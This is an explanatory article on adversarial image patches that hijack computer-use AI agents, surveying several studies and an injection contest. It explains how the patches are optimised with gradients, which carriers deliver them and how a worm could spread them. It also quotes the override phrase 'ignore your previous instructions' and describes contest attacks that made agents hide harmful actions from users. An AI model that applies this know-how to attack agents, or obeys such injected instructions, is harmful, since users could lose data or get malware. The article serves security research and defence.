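# Malicious image patches that hijack computer-use agents

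## How an image on the screen can steer a computer-use agent

A malicious image patch is a region of a screen whose pixels an attacker has altered so that an AI agent capturing the screen does what the attacker chose. To a person, the region looks like an ordinary picture. Whatever brings the patch onto the screen, such as a desktop wallpaper, social media post, advertisement or document, is called its carrier. The patch targets computer-use agents, which are AI systems that read screenshots and operate a computer by mouse, keyboard or code (some papers call them "OS agents" or "GUI agents"). Each agent runs on a vision-language model, called its backbone, which takes images and text as input and writes text.

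A manipulated image can make a chatbot write something false or offensive. A computer-use agent's text turns into clicks and commands on someone's machine, so the same manipulation can make the agent delete a folder or copy a private key. Researchers have built image patches that do this in test environments. How far the danger extends beyond those environments is disputed. The dispute is about whether a patch still works after a window moves or software shrinks the screenshot, whether it works on a model the attacker never had, whether the model's text leads to a real action, and whether a defence can stop the attack without making the agent worse at its job. All of these depend on how the agent gets from a screenshot to an action.

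### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to install tmux, a terminal program, and the agent opens a web page with instructions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, start from roughly this case and describe each pass through the agent's loop with three functions. The model M turns the screenshot I, the user's task b and the history h into text y. The action parser P turns that text into an action a. The environment T carries out the action, which moves the computer from state E to a new state E′:

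y = M(I, b, h),  a = P(y),  E′ = T(E, a)

An attacker with a patch can change part of I and nothing else. Any harm has to travel through the other terms.

The pass begins with a screenshot, which is a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the first study of malicious image patches, used screenshots of 3239 by 2159 pixels, or about 21 million numbers each.

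Some agents then run a screen parser, a separate component that finds the buttons, text and icons in the screenshot. The parser produces an overlay of numbered boxes, which the agent lays on top of the screenshot, and a text list of each box's type, description and position. Entry 59 might be an icon described as "Calendar" at the bottom of the screen. The parser that Aichberger and colleagues used found 18 elements on a plain desktop and 62 on a social media page. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that web agents can also build the list from the page's own code. The usual source is the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers.

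The next step is resizing, because most backbones accept only images up to a certain size. In Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic shrinks a 3456 by 2234 screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro to roughly 1372 by 887, so each pixel the model receives covers more than six captured pixels. An attacker can alter only the image on the screen, so the alteration has to survive resizing.

The backbone now receives the resized image and text containing the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, notes on earlier steps and the parser's list. In the two settings that Aichberger and colleagues studied, this text ran to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) on the desktop and 5,200 on the social media page, and the patch has to steer the model despite all of it. The model writes its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The answer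 usually contains some reasoning about the screen, a plan and the next action.

The action parser discards the reasoning and keeps the command, such as a click on element 21, which other software then carries out. Gemini gives click positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, and the developer's program has to scale them to the real screen, so a click at (450, 120) lands on pixel (648, 108) of a 1440 by 900 display. Some agents write code instead of issuing single clicks. OpenAI recommends this for its GPT-6 Astra model because one script can combine many actions with loops and conditions. After the action, the agent takes a new screenshot and the loop starts again. Text can fail to become an action during parsing or execution, so Liu and colleagues count the output, the parsed action and the real effect separately.

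### What agents in late 2026 take in

Current products differ in how much rests on the screenshot. The table leaves out the user's request, which reaches the model in every case.

| Interface | What the model receives | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use tool | Screenshots | Clicks at pixel coordinates, keystrokes |
| Claude browser use tool | Screenshots and the page's accessibility tree | Clicks on listed elements or at coordinates, keystrokes |
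| OpenAI ComputerToolset | Screenshots | Mouse and keyboard actions |
| OpenAI BrowserToolset | Page text and controls, plus images if the developer's program supplies them | Calls to the browser functions the developer allows |
| Gemini Computer Use | Screenshots, plus the page address in Google's sample code | Clicks on a 1000 by 1000 grid, keystrokes |

These are building blocks for developers, but ordinary users meet the same designs in finished applications. The ChatGPT desktop app has a Computer plugin for desktop programs and separate plugins for its built-in browser and for Chrome. On a Mac, the Computer plugin needs permission to record the screen, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Claude Code first tries a direct connection to the service, then a shell command, then a Chrome extension, and uses screen control only for programs that none of these can reach.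 A patch cannot affect the agent during steps in which it takes no screenshot.

Page structure gives the model a second description of the page, which altered pixels don't change. According to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, it lets an agent act on a specific field or button instead of a position on the screen. But images can still steer the agent. Han and colleagues point out that agents that take their list of elements from the page's code still use the screenshot to tell similar items apart, such as two products in a shop's grid. Some content also has no useful entry in the accessibility tree. For interfaces drawn as a single canvas, or for embedded video, Anthropic's *Browser use tool* has Claude work from screenshots and click by coordinate.

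### Why a small change in pixels can change the text

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a toy model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the score. With n pixel values and weights of typical size w, the score rises by n × w × ε. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves the score by only about √n × w × ε. A colour patch of 1000 by 1000 pixels has three million values, so the coordinated change moves the score about 1,700 times as far as the random one, though neither alters any value by more than ε. This is why a model can handle a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a picture that looks cleaner.

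A real backbone is far from linear, and its "weights" for a given pixel depend on all the other pixels and on the text. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still calculate them. The attacker first chooses a target text, such as a command in the agent's own format. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to write that text. It is the sum of −log p over the target's tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the earlier ones. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The attacker slightly lowers the pixel values whose number is positive and raises those whose number is negative. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. An attacker without the parameters could change the values one by one and observe the model's output probabilities,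 if the provider reveals them, but for the same patch that would take three million trials per step. Some estimation methods need fewer trials, but their results are noisier.

The gradient is accurate only near the current image, so the attacker takes a small step, recalculates and repeats, often thousands of times, moving any value outside the permitted range back into it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Aichberger and colleagues stop when every token of the target has a probability above 99%. The threshold needs to be high because the command has to come out whole. If the model samples its tokens at random from these probabilities, a 33-token command appears intact about 3 times in 100 at 90% per token, compared with about 72 times in 100 at 99%.

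Parts of the agent have no usable gradient, because a screen parser either draws a box or does not, and an action parser either accepts a command or rejects it. Aichberger and colleagues run the screen parser first and optimise the patch on the picture with the boxes already drawn. They keep the patch clear of those boxes and check at intervals that the parser has not drawn a new one inside it. They also replace resizing with a smooth approximation. For the action parser, Liu and colleagues optimise for a target string that it should accept, then check whether it does.

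An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model, and black-box if the attacker can only observe the model's behaviour. A white-box attack does not require access to the victim's machine. Han and colleagues give their attacker full access to the agent's code and an open-weight backbone while making the image, but once the image is on a website, the attacker cannot inspect the running agent or change anything else on the page. The makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot compute gradients for those models. They can optimise a patch on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised for.

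### What the perturbation budget limits

Without a limit, the optimisation could turn the picture into garish noise, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. They express it as a fraction of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The constraint is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of all the changes, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them in absolute size, and ε is the budget.

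Aichberger and colleagues use a budget of 25/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value of a pixel by up to 25 levels. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 250, red can range from 95 to 145, green from 39 to 89, and blue from 225 to 255, the top of the scale. If the optimisation produces a red value of 151.6, the attacker rounds the change to a whole number and then reduces it to 25, so red becomes 145. Liu and colleagues use a budget of 0.1255, or 32 levels, so in their experiments the same red value could range from 88 to 152.

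The budget limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so all three million values in a large patch can move by the full 25 levels. In the toy model, the attacker's total push is proportional to both the budget and the number of values, so a success rate means little without the budget and patch size. The budget is also only a rough measure of what people notice. A change of 25 levels, a tenth of the scale, can be invisible in foliage but show up as mottling on a clear sky. This seems to be why Aichberger and colleagues reduced the permitted change towards the corners of their wallpaper patch, so that it averaged about 3/255. They kept the full 25/255 for the image in a social media post.

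### From image classifiers to agents

Researchers first saw this effect in image classifiers, models that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Aichberger and colleagues report that Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) made classifiers give wrong labels with high confidence by altering pictures in ways people could not see. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Training on them makes models more resistant, but attackers have kept finding ways to fool models that seemed robust.

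A decade later, Bailey and colleagues targeted generated text in *Image Hijacks* (2024). They fed optimised images directly to a vision-language model with access to tools, making it issue a call of the attacker's choosing, such as one that emails private data to the attacker. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu and colleagues came closer to attacking a working agent by altering images that an agent meets on web pages. The altered images caused a captioning model to give the agent a false description, which misled the agent. This route is indirect because the agent must still work out the harmful steps itself. Aichberger and colleagues, whose own patches encode the entire command, found that such attacks often stall at this point because the compromised agent cannot put the harmful program together.

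Attacking an agent through its screen is harder than attacking a classifier, partly because the attacker controls only one rectangle, such as a product photo or a post in a feed, rather than the whole image. The surrounding content belongs to other people and changes between visits, so a patch optimised on a single screenshot may fail on other screens. Attackers commonly address this with a universal patch, minimising the average loss over many screens and requests and hoping that the result also works on unseen ones.

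The attacker may guess that visitors to a shop want to buy something, but Han and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the exact wording of the user's request nor what the agent did on earlier pages. The agent may have taken ten steps before a patch comes into view, and the model's input includes notes on all of them.

A malicious patch must make the agent produce text that its parser recognises, down to the brackets and function names, whereas an attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label. Even a correctly formatted command can select the wrong element, because many agents refer to elements by number and the numbers change with the page. Element 21 may be the attacker's product on one visit and a competitor's on the next. A patch that always produces "click element 21" therefore can't reliably select a particular product, so Han and colleagues optimise for whichever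 number the attacker's element has on each version of the page. A patch that makes the agent open a terminal and type a command avoids this problem, provided the agent has access to a terminal.

### Patches and visible injections

Most attacks on computer-use agents use no hidden pixels. A visible injection uses instructions or fake interface elements that a person could read on the screen. For example, a web page might contain the words "ignore your previous instructions and navigate to", followed by an address. Anthropic uses this example to warn developers that Claude sometimes obeys such text. Fake pop-up windows are also visible injections, as is fine print in pale grey, because a person who looked closely could read it.

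In the example of the user who wants tmux installed, the malicious patch is an illustration next to the instructions, with no words addressed to the agent. Partway through the job, the agent opens a terminal and copies the user's SSH private key, which gives access to the user's other machines, into a folder the attacker chose. This theft is among the goals Liu and colleagues tested, using isolated virtual machines and web pages they controlled.

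A visible injection works through the meaning of its text, so anyone can write one without access to a model's weights, and the same sentence may divert several agents. Its text can also be detected. Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots that Claude's computer use tool returns, to flag likely injections, and Google offers developers an optional scan of screenshots for hidden instructions. A filter that searches for suspicious wording will find none in a patch. But to make a patch, the attacker must optimise an image using a model whose gradients they can compute, and the image must still work on somebody else's screen.

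## The view that malicious patches are a practical threat

*Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should deal with patches before computer-use agents become common. It supports this with a scenario like this one: a company's marketing department runs an agent that posts its material on Bluesky, Instagram, Reddit and other sites. The agent takes screenshots as it works, and one of them includes someone else's post containing a malicious image patch. The agent then abandons the upload, opens a website that the attacker controls and installs malware from it, although nobody at the company has clicked on anything. Aichberger and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2025.

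The evidence for this view is an experiment in which a single image made an agent write a harmful program, even for user requests and screens the researchers had not used in making the image. The researchers also argue, without having tested either claim, that a patch could spread itself from agent to agent and that, with hundreds of millions of users, even a very low success rate would do serious damage.

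Part of the experimental result was already known. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) had made LLaVA, an open-weight vision-language model, write a sentence of their choice in reply to requests outside the set they optimised on. They tried patches at a fixed place in the image and patches whose position varied, and mentioned an assistant that reads screenshots as a possible victim. A real agent is harder to attack because of its screen parser, the unknown content around the patch and the earlier steps of the task. But as Aichberger and colleagues point out, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to give the image to the model, because the agent captures whatever is on the screen.

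### The optimisation problem

The attacker starts from a screenshot s. The screen parser g turns it into an overlay of numbered boxes, m, and a text list, d. The attacker then looks for a region R of the screen and a set of pixel changes δ that

minimise L( f( p, q( l(s, m) + δ ) ), y )

subject to g(s + δ) = g(s) = (m, d), with m empty inside R, and with δ zero outside R and no larger than ε inside it.

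In this expression, the function l first lays the boxes over the screenshot, the attacker then adds δ to the result, and q resizes the picture for the backbone f. The text p is everything else the backbone receives, including the list d. The target y is the program the attacker wants the model to write, L is the loss, and ε is the perturbation budget of 25/255.

The condition g(s + δ) = g(s) is necessary because the attacker optimises the patch on a screenshot that already has the parser's boxes on it, but on the victim's machine the parser runs after the patch appears. If the patch made the parser detect an extra button, the numbering would shift, and the backbone would receive a different overlay and list from those used in the optimisation. According to Aichberger and colleagues, the condition usually holds in practice because the budget is small.

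Searching over all regions and all pixel changes together would be very hard, so the researchers first pick a region without boxes and then optimise only the pixel changes, δ. For a post in a feed, the website's layout already fixes the region.

A patch made this way is optimised for one request and one screenshot. To make a universal patch, the researchers use all 144 combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, processing eight random combinations at a time. They stop when all eight meet the 99% threshold for every token of the target. Patches for a single combination took 600 to 3,000 optimisation steps, and universal patches took 20,000 to 28,000. An attacker would run this optimisation once and could then use the same image on every victim.

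### Encoding the whole program

An attacker could also plant a falsehood and leave the agent to work out the harmful steps. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how often such attacks succeed. They wrote 200 attack tasks for working copies of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. In one set-up, an open-weight captioning model described the images on the page, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the actions using the captions and a screenshot. The researchers altered a single image on the page, changing no colour value by more than 16 levels. This put their text into 92% of the captions, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 31% of the tasks. About two-thirds of the attacks that got a false caption to GPT-4o therefore failed at the next stage. With the older GPT-4V, the attack succeeded in 67% of the tasks. Wu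 and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

These losses add up with every decision the attacker leaves to the agent. If a harmful task takes five steps, and the agent takes the intended step 80% of the time, it completes the task about one time in three. A patch that encodes the complete program leaves no such decisions, because the agent's software executes everything the model has written. One program that Aichberger and colleagues used has five commands, which open the browser, move the mouse to where the address bar should be, click, type an address and press Enter. Under its standing instructions, the agent should take no more than one action per step, but its software accepts longer programs. The target output also omits the screen description and plan that the model normally writes before its code, so the model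 writes no reasoning that could reveal the conflict with the user's request.

This reliability comes with a narrower choice of victims. Wu and colleagues could attack an agent built on GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, because they needed gradients only for the captioning model. To encode a whole program, the attacker needs gradients for the backbone itself or for a very similar model. The two studies also measured success differently. Wu and colleagues counted a success when a script confirmed the attacker's goal in the final state of the website or in the agent's answer, whereas Aichberger and colleagues counted one when the model produced the intended output.

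### The experiment in Windows Agent Arena

Aichberger and colleagues worked in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 tasks in 12 domains, including web browsing, file management and office documents. They kept its default agent, which can run any Python code and whose instructions tell the model that the user has given "full and complete permission" to do so. The agent used OmniParser to parse the screen, and its backbone was the instruction-tuned, 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model from Meta.

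In the desktop setting, the patch was a 1000 by 1000 pixel square in the middle of a computer-generated wallpaper and filled about one-seventh of the screen. In the social media setting, it was a 900 by 900 pixel picture from a randomly chosen Bluesky post and filled a little under one-eighth. The researchers collected 24 screenshots for each setting. The desktop screenshots differed in the positions of the icons, none of which covered the patch. The Bluesky screenshots always showed the post with the patch first and differed in the posts below it.

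In each setting, the researchers used 12 screenshots to optimise the patch and kept the other 12 for testing only. They split the user requests in the same way, with one request from each domain in each set, so the unseen requests are new tasks similar to those used in optimisation. For instance, the optimisation set has a request for a three-hour timer in the clock app, and the test set has one for a half-hour timer.

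The patches were meant to make the agent run one of two programs. The first, 33 tokens long, would exhaust the computer's memory. The second, 52 tokens long, would open a pornographic website, which could get an employee fired. An attacker would substitute the address of their own site. Because both programs worked, the researchers expect that others using the commands available to the agent would work too. Neither program steals data, although the researchers give theft as one of their main examples of the harm a patch could do.

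The researchers scored what the model wrote and counted an output as a success only if it matched the target exactly. Under this strict rule, a harmless extra line counts as a failure even if the program would still run. Bailey and colleagues had used much the same rule, reasoning that a garbled web address is useless to the attacker. But exact matching also counts some attacks as successes that would fail on a real machine, for example because the browser opens with its address bar in a different place. Liu and colleagues treat the target text only as a proxy for the effect the attacker wants.

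The scores also depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it picks each token with a chance equal to its probability, so it sometimes picks a less probable one.

Patches optimised for one request and one screenshot scored 1.00 on that combination at every temperature, meaning that every output matched the target. With the same screenshot and an unseen request, the scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 at temperature 0 and from 0.31 to 0.66 at temperature 1, depending on the setting and the target. The same patches scored 0.00 on unseen screenshots, even when only the desktop icons had been rearranged.

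The case for a practical threat therefore depends on the universal patches. On unseen requests and screenshots, all four had a success rate of 1.00 at temperature 0 and between 0.75 and 0.90 at temperature 1. The researchers also tested the same patches with a different screen parser, which combines an object detector with text recognition. This parser finds different elements from the first one, draws different boxes and describes them differently. The table gives the share of outputs that exactly matched the target for unseen requests and screenshots.

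| Carrier and target | OmniParser, temperature 0 | OmniParser, temperature 1 | Other parser, temperature 0 | Other parser, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, memory | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Wallpaper, website | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky post, memory | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Bluesky post, website | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

With OmniParser, the universal patches worked about as well on unseen screens as the optimisation required on the screens used to train them. A score of 0.75 for a 33-token program corresponds to a probability of about 99.1% for each correct token, and a score of 0.90 for a 52-token program corresponds to about 99.8%. Both are above the 99% at which the researchers stopped optimising.

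With the other parser, the website patch in the Bluesky post succeeded almost as often at temperature 0 as it had with the first, while the one in the wallpaper succeeded less than half as often. Still, the optimisation used none of this parser's boxes or descriptions, so a patch evidently does not need one exact overlay to work.

The memory patch in the wallpaper worked about as well on unseen requests as on familiar ones, but it worked less well on unseen screenshots, even though only the icons had moved. With the other parser at temperature 0, it scored 0.78 on familiar requests and 0.82 on unseen ones when the screenshots were familiar, and 0.60 and 0.59 when they were unseen.

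In the marketing scenario, the agent has already been working for a while when it comes across the patch. To imitate this, the researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest content on Bluesky, starting from a desktop with no open windows. When it reached the site, it had taken one to ten steps, and notes on those steps became part of the model's input. The researchers then placed the patch in their Bluesky screenshots and sampled the model's next output. On unseen screenshots at temperature 0, the memory patch had a success rate of 0.67 and the website patch 0.42, compared with 1.00 for both without the earlier steps.

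At temperature 1, the scores after several steps were 0.45 and 0.38. The agent reached Bluesky in only one of five attempts at that temperature, so these scores seem to come from a single run. Aichberger and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a lower temperature to be reliable, and patches generally work better at lower temperatures. A developer who raised the temperature to disrupt patches would also make the agent less reliable.

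In all these tests, the attacker optimised the patch on the victim's own backbone. A patch optimised jointly on three Llama models failed on a fourth.

### Ways onto the screen

Aichberger and colleagues tested patches in a wallpaper and in a social media post. They proposed online advertisements and PDF documents as further carriers but did not test them. Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, which is based on interviews with the researchers, presents all four as carriers that the study had shown to work.

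A malicious wallpaper can stay in place for months, and the agent captures the patch whenever no window covers it. But the victim first has to choose the attacker's picture, perhaps from a website with free wallpapers. A social media post reaches people who haven't chosen the picture, but it moves down the feed as new posts arrive, and the researchers tested it only at the top.

Advertisers can choose their audience, and Aichberger and colleagues suggest that attackers could target people who are likely to use agents. The small size of advertisements may be an obstacle. A common format measures 300 by 250 pixels, or 75,000 in total, compared with 810,000 in the Bluesky picture. Even on a high-resolution display that doubles both dimensions, the advertisement would have only 300,000. Wu and colleagues found that an image's size relative to the screenshot mattered for a different kind of image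 attack. An altered image 128 pixels wide succeeded in 22% of trials in a screenshot 512 pixels wide, compared with 13% in a screenshot 2,048 pixels wide.

A PDF would suit an attack on a particular person or firm. The attacker could send it as an invoice or a job application, and an agent that processes such documents would open it and take screenshots of its pages. An image in a PDF can fill most of the screen, though its size depends on the zoom level.

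Text filters cannot catch a patch in any of these carriers, and programs that look for altered images may miss it too. Aichberger and colleagues, who regard the difficulty of detection as one of the main dangers, cite earlier work in which attackers evaded ten proposed detectors by changing the loss function. They also propose defences, such as a verifier that checks the next action against the user's request without seeing the screen. An altered image also protects the attacker because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a seller can plausibly deny having tampered with a product photo.

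Slow progress in defending image classifiers gives some reason to expect that the weakness will last. Bailey and colleagues cite a standard test in which attackers may alter each colour value in a picture by up to 8 levels. The best model classified 65.88% of the altered pictures correctly in October 2020 and 70.69% in August 2023. They argue that if vision-language models are as hard to protect, the problem could remain unsolved for years.

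Even a patch with a short program can be useful to an attacker. Once the agent has opened the attacker's website, the attacker controls the whole page and can add visible instructions, fake buttons and more patches. Lukas Aichberger, the study's lead author, told Scientific American that an attacker could send the agent through several such websites, each with a new set of actions. The study leaves these chains to future work. Each link would be another chance for the attack to fail, and a chain of five links that each work 90% of the time would succeed about 59% of the time. But the attacker would design every page after the first, so the patches on those pages would not have to work alongside other people's content.

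### Whether a patch could spread by itself

Yarin Gal, another of the study's authors, described to Scientific American an attack that would act as a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. In his example, a picture of Taylor Swift makes an agent repost it and send the user's passwords to the attacker. When a follower who also has an agent running sees the repost, that agent does the same.

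Aichberger and colleagues suggest a more specific design, in which the patch's effect depends on its position in the feed. At the top, it would make the agent send private data to the attacker. Further down, it would make the agent engage with the post so that more people see it. They propose this as future work and report no experiment in which a patch passed from one agent to another.

In the closest experiment with images, *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and each kept an album of recent pictures. They put one adversarial image into one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds of chat, the image had reached almost all the agents and was making them write harmful text.

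In each round, half of the agents ask a question and send a picture with it, and the other half answer and store the picture. Let c be the share of agents that carry the adversarial image. Let β be the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes the image to a partner who lacks it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image during a round because newer pictures push it out of the album. Then

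dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term contains a half because only the agent that asks can pass on the image. While c is small, it grows at a rate of β/2 − γ, so the image spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. When it spreads, it takes only slightly longer to infect a much larger number of agents. If every contact transmits the image and no agent loses it, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

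Gu and colleagues ran all their agents on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and paired every agent with another in every round. Real agents run on many different models. If the image works on only a share h of the agents, the first term becomes βc(h − c)/2, and the image spreads only if βh is greater than 2γ. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, more than a quarter of all agents would have to use a vulnerable model for the image to spread.

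Contact is also less certain on a social network than in the simulation. A worm grows there only if each hijacked agent causes, on average, more than one further hijacking, so the same patch can die out or spread widely depending on its audience. As an invented example, suppose a repost reaches 300 followers, and 1% of them have an agent that captures it. If a quarter of these three agents use a vulnerable backbone and the patch works three times out of four, each hijacking causes 0.56 others on average, and the outbreak ends after about two victims, including the first. If the repost reaches 1,000 followers instead, each hijacking causes 1.9 others, and the number of new victims almost doubles with every round of reposts.

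Large accounts also matter more than an average suggests. The agent in the marketing scenario runs a company's social media pages, which may have hundreds of thousands of followers. Hijacking that one agent could bring the patch to more screens than hijacking the agents of hundreds of private users. Reposting need not degrade the image, because a repost usually displays the original file.

A worm driven by a language model has already worked in a laboratory, though it did not use images. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how the worm copied itself from machine to machine on an isolated network by exploiting security vulnerabilities.

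### One success in a million

Aichberger and colleagues accept that an agent has to encounter the patch, and that the patch works best if the attacker made it for the agent's backbone or a very similar one. They argue that the number of users could make up for both limits. If agents become as popular as chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems.

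The multiplication is right, since 300 million users times one in a million gives 300 systems. But the success rate in this calculation is the chance that a randomly chosen user becomes a victim, and most users may never have the patch on their screen. It is a product of four probabilities:

success rate = e × b × w × x

Here e is the chance that the user's agent captures the patch, b is the chance that this agent has a backbone on which the patch works, w is the chance that the model then writes the target, and x is the chance that the program has its intended effect. The experiment in Windows Agent Arena measured only w. That chance was at least 0.75 for universal patches with OmniParser on unseen requests and screens, and lower with the other parser or after several steps of work.

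Suppose w is 0.75 and x is 0.5, which is a guess. Then 800 agents with a vulnerable backbone would have to capture the patch to produce 300 victims. If 1% of all agents have such a backbone and the patch reaches agents at random, 80,000 agents would have to capture it. A popular post or an advertising campaign could plausibly reach that many once agents are common. If only one agent in 10,000 has a vulnerable backbone, the number rises to eight million, which is a lot for a single image.

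The argument fails if no widely used agent has a vulnerable backbone, because b is then zero and adding more users changes nothing. Even a success rate of one in a million assumes that the attacker can make a patch for a model that a fair number of people use. Aichberger told Scientific American that the researchers need access to the language model inside the agent. His co-author Alasdair Paren, responding to the idea that secrecy protects the other models, said that many companies want "security through obscurity", but that vulnerabilities are hard to point out in systems outsiders don't understand. This is a reason not to assume that b is zero for such models, but it doesn't show how large b might be.

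Attackers can also improve their odds by placing patches where vulnerable agents are common, such as a forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Agents that capture a patch there are much more likely than agents in general to have a vulnerable backbone, so a small audience may be enough.

An agent may also capture the same patch many times. If a wallpaper patch works in 1% of captures, and captures are independent, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 captures. Repetition helps the attacker only with conditions that change between captures, such as the random sampling of tokens or the arrangement of the icons. It doesn't help if the agent uses a backbone the patch doesn't work on, since the backbone stays the same from one capture to the next.

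Scientific American reported no known attacks with such images outside experiments. Agents were only beginning to spread when the article was published, and Gal expected them to become common within two years. With few agents in use, attackers would have had little motive to try such an attack, and anyone would have been unlikely to notice one.

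## The view that the threat is narrower than the first results suggest

Most of the reasons to think malicious image patches are a limited threat come from researchers who themselves build attacks on agents. None of them argues that patches are harmless, and some have gone on to make stronger ones, but together their findings support four claims.

1. The first tests kept the patch in place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, make this criticism directly. They point out that Aichberger and colleagues varied the surroundings of their patch only slightly and never moved it, whereas a shopping site may show the same picture somewhere else on the next visit. Earlier methods mostly failed when they re-created them on changing pages, so they conclude that researchers had overestimated these attacks.

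2. The attacker needs the backbone's weights. Aichberger and colleagues list this among the limits of their own attack, which requires the agent to run on a model the attacker used in making the patch. It would follow that agents with private weights, such as those built on Claude, are out of reach, but that is an inference from the study, and the researchers do not draw it.

3. Hijacked text often fails to become an action. Liu and colleagues warn against equating the two, because their patches produced the target text in 84.5% of cases but the intended real effect in only 20.3%.

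4. Attackers have easier routes. Visible injections need neither weights nor optimisation. Several studies measure how well they work, but the conclusion that attackers will therefore not bother with patches is an inference from their results.

Liu and colleagues come closest to stating the full narrower view. They conclude that a patch can do real damage if the attacker controls part of the page and has optimised the patch for the agent's backbone and action parser, "not that any image patch can attack any agent".

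Even a perfect patch would add little to the danger if an attacker could get the same result by typing a visible instruction, so the added threat depends on what such text injections can achieve.

### What a written instruction can do

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added fake pop-ups to two standard test environments. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their success rate on the original tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help. But these were early agents, and clicking on a pop-up does not by itself mean that anything was stolen.

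Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, tested whether agents go on to carry out the harmful action. They built 306 test pages imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker's text appears in a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites, and in a chat message or an email on the other two. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and the attacker's text contains a different instruction, such as to find a file of bank details on the computer and copy them into a form. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design. A person would easily notice the text, but the researchers assume that nobody is watching.

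Three language models read the log of each run and voted on whether the agent had completed the malicious task. Their majority verdict matched human judgement in 95% of the cases used to check it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded by this measure for the two computer-use agents and three of the six browser agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
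|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer use to Anthropic's defences, which the browser agents lacked. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the two groups faced different test cases and the browser agents could also find the attacker's text in the page's code. The computer-use agents are the better comparison for a patch, since they relied on screenshots. Even against them, text in a chat message or an email worked between 37% and 51% of the time, on models whose weights no outsider has.

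Whether a written instruction succeeds depends heavily on what the user has asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user wanted it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user wanted only a summary of them. According to the researchers, this is because sending information to somebody looks like a natural part of replying. Patches may depend less on how well the malicious task fits the request, since the universal patches in the first study worked for unrelated requests, from setting a timer to editing a document.

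### The 2026 competition

The largest body of evidence on newer models comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts.

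Eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use. In these, the agent worked from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard, on mock booking systems, approval pages and dashboards for content moderators. The participant could fill one space on the page, such as a sidebar or an advertisement. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave any sign of it out of its final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message.

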